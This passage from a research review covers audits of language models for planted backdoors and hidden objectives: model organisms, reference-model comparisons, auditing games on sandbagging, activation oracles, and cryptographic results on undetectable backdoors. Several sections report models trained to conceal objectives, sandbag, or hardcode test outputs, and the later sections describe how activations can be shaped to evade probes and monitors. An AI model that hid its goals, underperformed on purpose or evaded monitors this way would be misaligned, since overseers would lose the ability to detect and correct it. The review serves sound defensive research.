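Mixing in ordinary data sometimes also made the organisms learn the intended behaviour less well, which could have been why the traces faded. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues gave small OLMo and Gemma models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often.

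With the strength of the quirk held roughly constant, mixing ordinary data into the training had no consistent effect on how easily the quirk could be read from the model's activations. The team added one ordinary example for every example of the quirk, and tested the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed versions, the mixed version was clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two, and about the same in four. So a model organism trained on mixed data is not necessarily a more realistic test.

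But the broader worry grew, because how easy a quirk was to find depended heavily on how the team had trained it into the model. The most realistic method was to rebuild a stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk's data included, and this usually produced the hardest or second-hardest version for the oracles. The other training methods ranked differently across quirks and between the two base models. Even training the same submarine habit with new data changed how easy it was to find.

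The largest drop came from distillation, which here meant training clean models on the answers of models that had the quirks. These students behaved much like their teachers, but the oracles identified their quirks only 16% of the time, compared with 41% for models trained directly. The rate was under 6% for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. One possible reason is that the teachers learned from text in an unnatural style, which had its own effect on them. The students learned from the teachers' ordinary writing, so they acquired the quirk without the style.

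The results may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviours, because these models had only about a billion parameters and a preference for submarines is much simpler than sabotage. Still, the students had a clean earlier version to compare with, and the comparison helped much less than it did for the usual kind of model organism.

The objection applies less to Haselhorst and colleagues' method, which trains a reference to match the suspect. A constant lean towards baking would also be present on ordinary prompts, so the reference would learn it and it would cancel out of the score. They also trained their own backdoors on data that was 90% ordinary. However, they acknowledge that organisms they built themselves may be easier to detect than behaviours that arise naturally. The weight-difference monitors and the comparisons of individual neurons have no such matching step, so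 testing both on distilled models would be informative.

### When there is no clean copy

A comparison can't reveal anything that both models share, such as the language-switching triggers that the Gaperon models learned during pretraining. It would also miss a bad habit that a base model picked up by accident from its pretraining text.

Szablewski and colleagues point out that many of the largest commercial models have no natural reference for auditors to compare them with. Their best results generally depended on having a reference, and the methods often did poorly without one.

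Someone who downloads a model from a stranger can sometimes work out which public base it came from. The architecture may suggest a candidate. Minder and colleagues note that fine-tuned models tend to stay close to their base in their weights, so the downloader could check the guess by comparing the two files. A close match would show where the model came from, but not that the base was clean.

Developers publish some models in two versions, a raw base and a chat model, and the difference between them includes everything the chat training changed. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared the two versions of Qwen2.5, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China stood out. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed nothing similar, so the effect is probably specific to how Qwen's developers trained it. The team cautions that this can't establish whether anyone intended the effect. Two chat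 models can also differ on harmful or sensitive requests simply because their developers had different ideas about when to refuse.

A reference model from another family would at least not share the suspect's ancestry. When the team used a Llama model as the reference for a Qwen suspect, the method still worked, but the *z*-scores for triggers fell from 7–10 to 3–4. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger depends on near misses, and at that level their weaker signal can disappear into the noise.

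Trusting only the differences that appear with every one of several reference models would remove false alarms caused by one odd reference, but it would also hide some real differences. If a censored suspect is compared with three models, two of which are censored in the same way, only the third will differ from it, and an investigator following this rule would dismiss that difference as a quirk of the third model. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours to be harder to detect the earlier in training a model acquires them, and a behaviour acquired early enough will also be in the base model.

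## Do audits that look inside a model find more than audits that only question it?

An auditor with no clean copy for comparison can still study the suspect model's activations or question it. Studying activations takes special tools and a level of access that many auditors lack, so it matters whether this finds hidden behaviours that questioning would miss. Researchers have tested this with teams of people and, more recently, with AI agents that investigate dozens of models. Questioning has done better than one would expect from the usual arguments for giving auditors access to a model's internals.

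### The argument for access

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit cannot be rigorous if the auditor can only send queries. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, so they pick the ones that seem relevant, and their findings depend on that choice. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A query can prove that a failure exists by producing an example, but no finite number of queries can rule a failure out without further assumptions.

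Not everyone accepts this. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as input–output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

White-box access, as they define it, lets an auditor use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities, or try to understand its internal workings. Their evidence is strongest for gradients. Some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2, for example, used prompts found through gradient searches on open models.

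One example given for understanding the internals is an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Questioning the model can only turn up examples of pandering. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander. This is sound in principle, but a classifier can fail even when the information is there. In the Gaperon models, language probes classified the middle layers as English while those layers carried the signal for French.

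*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum every audit needs. Black-box results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, the same tests work on any kind of model, and the developer risks less by granting this access. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, since an auditor with the weights can still question the model. Casper and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the risk of leaks, such as having auditors work at the developer's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do. But their argument is about which methods each kind of access allows, and they don't measure how often auditors succeed.

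### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and others published a blind test of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had trained a model to please reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams of investigators found this hidden objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used, and Szablewski and colleagues describe teams identifying the objective by inspecting which features were active. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

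This was good evidence that people can uncover an objective that a model won't admit to. It is much weaker evidence about how much the autoencoders added, because there were only four teams and one model, and asking directly is the crudest way to question a model. Marks and others also used subtler ways, such as having the model write the *user's* next message. The game had no harmless models built to look suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added these to a later game, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, to see how often auditors would accuse the wrong model.

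Sometimes the training data is a better place to look than a model's answers or activations. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, scripted questioning did not expose a model's secret loyalty until the auditors knew whom it favoured, but screening the training data revealed poisoned examples.

### An agent with different tools

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate all 56 AuditBench models. In each run, the agent wrote about 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the guesses was right. They ran the agent 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

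The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the extra tools.

| Extra tool | Uses activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
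| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the suspect model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. Both gave the agent almost no advantage until a second model wrote a wide range of prompts. An ordinary chat window offers neither, so "black-box" here means more access than most customers have.

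These tools probably work because a model outside its usual role tends to reproduce its training data, which is also why Microsoft's scanner for memorised triggers works. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that used activations helped with this behaviour.

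Those tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had lighter training against confessing. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the tools. On models trained on demonstrations, it stayed at about 34%. Where the training against confessing was stronger, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than without them. No tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points in the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training.

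Looking inside the model helped more in some cases than it did on average. One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 runs. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15.

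The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoders and oracles because they read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the helper model could write prompts on any subject the agent suggested. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of legislation may barely show up in activations from prompts about other subjects. A fairer test would let the agent choose which prompts to read activations from.

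### Why the right evidence may not change the verdict

Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence. Several tools that did well on this check made little difference to the agent's success. They call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they looked through the agent's runs for explanations.

The agent often made poor use of its tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway.

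A tool can also take time away from a better method. Suppose a tool produces 50 leads for each model, and for 80% of models one of these leads is correct. An agent with time to follow ten leads at random will reach the correct one for only 16% of models. If that leaves no time for ordinary conversation, the agent would have done better using chat alone, which achieved 35.5%. Something like this happened with honesty steering, when the steered models confessed to faults they did not have and the agent investigated the confessions.

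Even a good clue may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to this behaviour. But the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for that kind of cheating. A person reading the descriptions of a few dozen neurons would face the same difficulty, because such a clue is obvious only to someone who already knows the answer.

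Better agents should narrow this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect, and Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models available now. But a stronger agent would probably also ask better questions, so it isn't clear that reading activations would gain more than questioning would.

### Models that give themselves away

Questioning can do well in a test simply because the model will describe its behaviour to anyone who asks. A white-box tool can also do well for the wrong reason. For example, if steering makes a model more talkative, the auditor may learn the answer from what the model says but credit the steering with revealing something inside it.

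*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as whether to buy a car given its colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other information, and a third learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

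When the models' explanations of their own behaviour were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based attribution improved the agent's predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used to find small circuits of neurons, helped most. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into words, did not reliably help.

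Zhong and colleagues think attribution worked because it measures which information affects the decision. The other tools mostly showed which information was in the prompt. The same distinction separates a unit that detects a trigger from one that controls the response.

They also derive a limit on how much a tool can help. Let *D* be the decisions the auditor has seen, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor,

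gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* is the information that the tool gives about the decision beyond what the auditor already had. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss is worth about 0.69. If the explanation already settles every decision, *I* is 0 and no tool can improve on it. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, the gain is at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. Real auditors are not perfect predictors, so a tool that only presents known information more clearly might still help them.

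Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a similar pattern in models that nobody had trained to explain or conceal anything. They gave each medical model one of three biases, such as choosing a lower dose when the patient was Asian, and had an AI agent audit 163 of the models three times each. The agent tended to do better by questioning alone when a model mentioned its bias more often in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering made the agent worse at finding a bias about age.

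Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 of Pando's models with a gentler method, and the logit lens became more useful on the models whose general abilities recovered most. The logit lens's poor results in Pando may therefore have been partly due to damage from training, though Wang and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation.

AuditBench avoids the easiest version of this problem, because its models were trained not to confess. But some of its behaviours, such as flattery, are visible in almost any conversation. If a model has a backdoor with a secret trigger, an auditor can talk to it for weeks without seeing the behaviour, and the model may be unable to describe it. Most of these comparisons therefore provide little evidence about such backdoors.

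### Asking a second model to read the activations

Activation oracles combine the two approaches, since the auditor asks questions in plain language but the answers come from activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how to build one. They start with a copy of the model under study and train it to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, for example "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, they add one of the suspect model's activation vectors, *v*, to the oracle's own vector at each placeholder, *h*:

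*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

The fraction scales *v* to length 1 without changing its direction, and multiplying by ‖*h*‖ then gives it the same length as *h*. If *h* has length 50 and *v* has length 200, the oracle receives *v* at a quarter of its original size. This scaling gives activations from different layers a usable strength.

Training used about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after a passage from its activations alone. Training took 10 hours on one high-end processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and the equivalent of 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. The oracle can read fine-tuned versions of the model without more training.

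The team tested oracles on models that hid a secret. In one game, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle matched or beat the best black-box method, which had the model finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

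An oracle can only report what is in the activations it receives. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can refuse a direct question about its secret without retrieving the secret, in which case the activations would not contain it. An oracle would also have nothing to read from a dormant backdoor whose units stay at 0 until the trigger arrives. Even when a concept is present, the oracle may fail to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that fail in this way on particular concepts.

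Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their activation oracle often gives wrong answers and doesn't indicate which answers are uncertain. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that auditors need an estimate of confidence, which current oracles don't provide. An oracle's answer is therefore a hypothesis to test on the model itself.

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, also produces written explanations of activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested it on auditing tasks, including catching a model that had made something up without saying so. They modified the method to reduce false claims in the explanations, and improved its results by drawing on several layers and positions at once. Every test score rose early in training, but longer training could lower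 some auditing scores.

### When some of the suspects are innocent

All the AuditBench models had a hidden behaviour, so an agent that suspected a model was always right. The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test with people. Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging, where a model appears less capable than it is. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their true ability unless a password was present. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits designed to attract suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

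The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First stage | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
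| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. After the first stage, it declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. Yew was the team's small trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a more capable model, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. The team's stated confidence is probably higher than its real confidence, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if the team reported at least 90%.

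The probes had in fact picked out Cedar. They gave it higher deception scores than the trusted reference across many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team found no way to correct for this. Because the blue team had no convincing way to check what the probes were measuring, it gave more weight to the transcripts, which led it to the wrong conclusion. This is much like the tool-to-agent gap, except that people, rather than an agent, failed to make use of what the tool had found.

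Training was the most useful kind of access. The blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew, which it had no time for, on a single correct answer to a task and measured how much the score improved. Cedar improved sharply, which exposed its hidden behaviour. Oak would have gained about 35 percentage points on the hacking challenges, but the team ran out of time to try it. The method can mislead, because harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it.

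After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models. They found some suspicious features, including one for admitting that information might be incorrect. But when they ran the unmodified model on the same tests, its most active feature was about refusing unethical requests, although it had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have taken that as a sign of sandbagging. The game had only one blue team and too few models to provide a reliable detection rate, but it is a reason to be cautious about rates from tests in which every model has a hidden behaviour.

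### Screening large numbers of models

In TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020, research teams built automatic detectors for backdoors, which the programme calls "Trojans", rather than investigating one model at length. Evaluators then ran the detectors on models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

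Two strategies emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector has reference models to learn from, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, works backwards from the behaviour to an input that sets it off. It needs much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models got larger. It also produces an input that anyone can try on the model, whereas an odd pattern in the weights still needs an explanation.

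The programme also found weaknesses that models learn from ordinary training data, which it calls natural trojans. For example, a model that has seen cows only in fields may rely on the grass to recognise them, and someone could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Detecting such a shortcut reveals a real weakness but doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

Methods that worked on images often failed on text and needed a lot of work to adapt. Reese and colleagues say traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, are subtle. The detectors Microsoft and others have since built for language models mostly avoid the problem by assuming a particular kind of trigger, behaviour or alteration.

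### What an audit can certify

A candidate trigger is the most useful result an audit can give a decision-maker, because anyone who can query the model can check it. For instance, an auditor might report that a certain string makes the model comply with 80 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 3 of 100 without it. Others can check this in the same way whether the auditor found the string through gradients, an oracle or a lucky guess. The check doesn't show whether someone put the weakness there, or who did.

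Auditors who look inside a model can also name a set of units and describe what changing them does. The decision-maker should expect results for other units with similar activations, as well as the effect on ordinary tasks. DeCNIP's units, for example, would pass a test of control but not one of specificity. Because different sets of units can often produce the same behaviour, auditors can claim to have found a set that controls it, but not the only one.

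The third possible result is an intervention that switches the behaviour off. To show that it works, the auditor measures the behaviour before and after the intervention, on prompts that were not used to design it. These measurements need to count the behaviour however the model words it, including reworded refusals if the behaviour is refusal. Even then, Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem and warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

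No audit can yet prove that nothing else is hidden. If an auditor tests a million randomly chosen prompts and sees no bad behaviour, they can be fairly confident that it occurs on fewer than about 3 in a million prompts of the same kind. At any higher rate *p*, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour, (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, would be below 5%. But an attacker doesn't choose a trigger at random from ordinary prompts. If only one of the 10<sup>15</sup> possible three-token strings works, a million random strings have a one-in-a-billion chance of including it.

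Looking inside a model could in principle find more than questioning it, because the weights contain the whole mechanism even if no one has the trigger. Casper and colleagues make this point and add that a thorough understanding of a model's computations could provide evidence against a failure, which queries can't. So far, researchers have reached that understanding only for simple tasks. A search of the activations that finds nothing is mostly evidence against the kinds of hidden behaviour it could have detected, so the audit should state which kinds those were.

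Developers can sometimes measure a model's abilities without first determining whether it is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer always restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that task, although it did not reliably distinguish them from the harmless models. They recommend that developers routinely use such training when they need to know what a model can do. The method requires a task with a correct answer to demonstrate, and they warn that a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might resist it.

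## Can a hidden behaviour escape every analysis of activations?

A backdoor may be impossible to find in a reasonable amount of time, even though the model's weights contain all of it. An encrypted message also contains the whole original, but nobody can read it without the key. Cryptographers have proved that certain networks can hide a backdoor about as well as encryption hides a message. They have also proved that defenders can sometimes protect themselves without finding the backdoor.

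### What the undetectability theorem covers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved with a very slight change. They prove two results about whether the bank could detect this backdoor.

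The first applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A malicious trainer can then add a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. Someone with the weights might notice the backdoor, but still couldn't efficiently find an input that triggers it.

In the second result, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing, even if the bank has the weights, the architecture and the training data. This rules out every efficient analysis of activations too, because activations can be computed from the weights. But the proof covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights, and it relies on an unproven assumption for each. For networks whose units compute cosines, it assumes that certain problems about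 high-dimensional lattices are hard. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on such problems being hard. For networks with ReLU units, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random graph.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this kind of guarantee to some deep networks with a frozen random first layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extended it to modern image classifiers. An extension to language models also exists, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, partly because even the honest models would have to contain deliberately scrambled programs. They also point out that, in the 2022 result for cosine networks, people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those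 made with the key, so the key gives its owner no special power.

All these results concern networks that a trainer deliberately built to hide something. They do not cover backdoors that arise from ordinary training, or backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples, which is how most of the language models in earlier sections acquired theirs.

### Backdoors from poisoned data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves something close to the opposite for poisoned examples. If an attacker can influence the model only through the labels, which determine the examples that receive the bad response, then a defender with as many labelled examples can learn any rule the attacker can teach. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 10,000 labelled examples, and the model then responds as the attacker intended to new triggers and new non-triggers. The training procedure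 has learned the attacker's rule from those examples, so a defender with 10,000 labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to train on, the attacker's models followed the rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a second rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, the attacker's and the defender's models both scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on the lists they were trained on, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

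The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor who has never seen the trigger doesn't have. Kaneko tried to get them using an existing method for reconstructing triggers. When a backdoor required several strings to appear together, this worked for up to eight strings, although with three or more the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, it usually failed within the 10,000 examples allowed. Kaneko also gave the reconstruction method the backdoor's exact response, which a real auditor might not know.

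The proof does not apply to an attacker who edits weights directly, as in Microsoft's work on dormant neurons. A reconstructed rule gives an auditor as many triggers as they need, but it doesn't identify any neurons.

### Judging one input at a time

Deciding whether a model has a backdoor may be harder than deciding whether the input that has just arrived is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the second task as a game:

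1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from an agreed class. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each half the time, and must say which.

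The defender has a full description of the function it is given, but never sees both versions. The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker has chosen *f*. Otherwise the attacker could start with an unusual function and make the "backdoored" one look normal. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose the *f* that answers 1 there, then move the 1 to a random input to make *f*\*. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would almost always see a function with a single 1 and an input on which it answers 0, and could only guess which version it had.

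With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, take the functions that answer 1 when a number is above some threshold. They can give either answer on the input 3, but no threshold gives 1 on 3 and 0 on 5, so their VC dimension is 1. If *d* is the VC dimension, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

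max(½, 1 − Θ(*d* · *ε*)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if *ε* is far below 1/*d*.

The defender wins by relearning the function. Suppose *d* is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in 10,000. The defender draws 2,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The chance that the sample contains an input the backdoor affects is at most 20%. If it contains none, the labels match the original function's, and the best known learning method predicts wrongly at most about 0.5% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer. With enough repetitions, the proof guarantees a success rate of about 98.5%.

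This learning method catches rarer triggers more easily, unlike ordinary testing, because the defender is less likely to relearn the backdoor along with the rest of the network's behaviour. But large networks have enormous VC dimensions, and the method takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, when the defender has limited time, any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, since they construct classes that are easy to defend but hard to learn. However, if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation both exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce obfuscation this strong, though Christiano and colleagues think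 a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

### Checking how the model reached its answer

Decision trees are an example where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any particular leaf that is 20 questions deep, so the chance that it ends at least that deep is at most about 0.1%. Suppose also that the attacker's change affects at most one input in a trillion. The trigger must then end at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to go that deep in the original tree, so it almost certainly does in the backdoored one. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes 20 or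 more questions.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the model computed its answer and involves no learning. It is the closest this theory comes to a search for the neurons behind a behaviour, and they have few other examples. They also describe a logical formula with a backdoor in which no single gate receives an unusual pattern of inputs. Checking one gate at a time would miss the backdoor, though rewriting the formula first might help. A network could presumably have the same problem, with every neuron's activation looking normal when the trigger is present.

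They study backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system would cooperate only when it saw signs that it was in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because nobody would insert a behaviour that has to work for a random trigger. Relearning the model is also a less convincing defence against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, and about giving the defender the training data and a record of the training process.

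### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even on undetectable backdoors and only requires querying the model. The paper compares it to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their introductory example is a program *P* that adds and subtracts on a clock with *n* hours, but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To find *x* + *y*, the defender picks a random number *u* and computes

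*P*(*P*(*x*, +, *u*), +, *P*(*y*, −, *u*)).

On a clock with 100 hours, let *x* be 30, *y* be 45 and *u* be 82. Then 30 + 82 gives 12, 45 − 82 gives 63, and 12 + 63 gives 75, the right answer. The three steps are all correct about 61% of the time, so the defender repeats the calculation with new values of *u* and takes the majority answer. Also tampering with the answer to 30 + 45 would hardly matter, because the defender almost never asks for that sum directly.

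The same idea works for a machine learning model if the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The defender queries the model at random points that look like ordinary inputs and combines the outputs into an answer for the input of interest. For some other functions, including shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model. In each case the result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

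The attacker can choose which input to corrupt, unlike in Christiano and colleagues' game. That makes this defence stronger than adding random noise to the input, an approach proposed in the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. Noise only produces queries near the original input, and an attacker can corrupt all the inputs in that region.

But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no such defence can work without some assumption about the true answers. Nobody has a simple formula relating a request for code to a good program, so the method can't yet be used on a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the method could eventually lead to practical defences. Even then, it would not reveal whether there had been a backdoor or which neurons were responsible for it.

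### Secrecy and variety

Monitors that read activations have no comparable guarantees. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that inputs or training can be designed to evade probes, sparse autoencoders and anomaly detectors, even when the defender repeatedly retrains a monitor. The analysis tools are vulnerable too. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that a tampered autoencoder can introduce a backdoor without changing the language model itself. An auditor can reduce this risk by training the autoencoder themselves, or by comparing the model's behaviour with and without it.

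Attacks that don't target a monitor are much easier to catch. Bailey and colleagues tested probes on a range of standard jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. The better probes typically caught at least 90% of the jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless inputs, even though they hadn't been trained on any jailbreaks.

Keeping the monitor secret should therefore help against outsiders, who can't easily optimise against something they can't query. Secrecy helps less against a developer who runs the monitor, or when the monitor's verdicts reach the model. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) found that models can learn to use earlier verdicts to evade a monitor, though off-the-shelf models can't yet do this unaided.

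Keeping a monitor secret also offers less protection if a model that learns to evade one monitor can evade others like it. Gupta (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that this happened with monitors that score each token separately, while monitors that use the whole text withstood the same training. This is some reason to use several kinds of monitor. But the 2026 study of prior feedback expresses doubt that combining different monitors, or checking for abnormal activations, would still work against a model that developed the ability to evade monitors naturally.

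A check that doesn't use activations would probably add more. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether an input depends on the same weights as inputs the defender trusts. They make many copies of the model with slightly altered weights and record how each copy's loss changes on the new input and on the trusted ones. For the new input, they measure loss against the original model's own answer, so they don't need to know the right one. In the basic version,

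score(*x*) = average over trusted inputs *z* of correlation(loss on *x*, loss on *z*),

with each correlation taken across the altered copies. A low score is suspicious. The toy network from earlier shows why. Changing the trigger's weight in *h*<sub>3</sub> changes the output on a triggered input but has no effect on clean inputs, where *t* is 0. The losses on the two kinds of input therefore don't move together as closely as the losses on two clean inputs do.

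On several types of language-model backdoor, this score ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 98% of the time, even for models altered to evade activation monitors. However, those alterations did not target this method, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. The method also requires running the model many times.

### Checking where the weights came from

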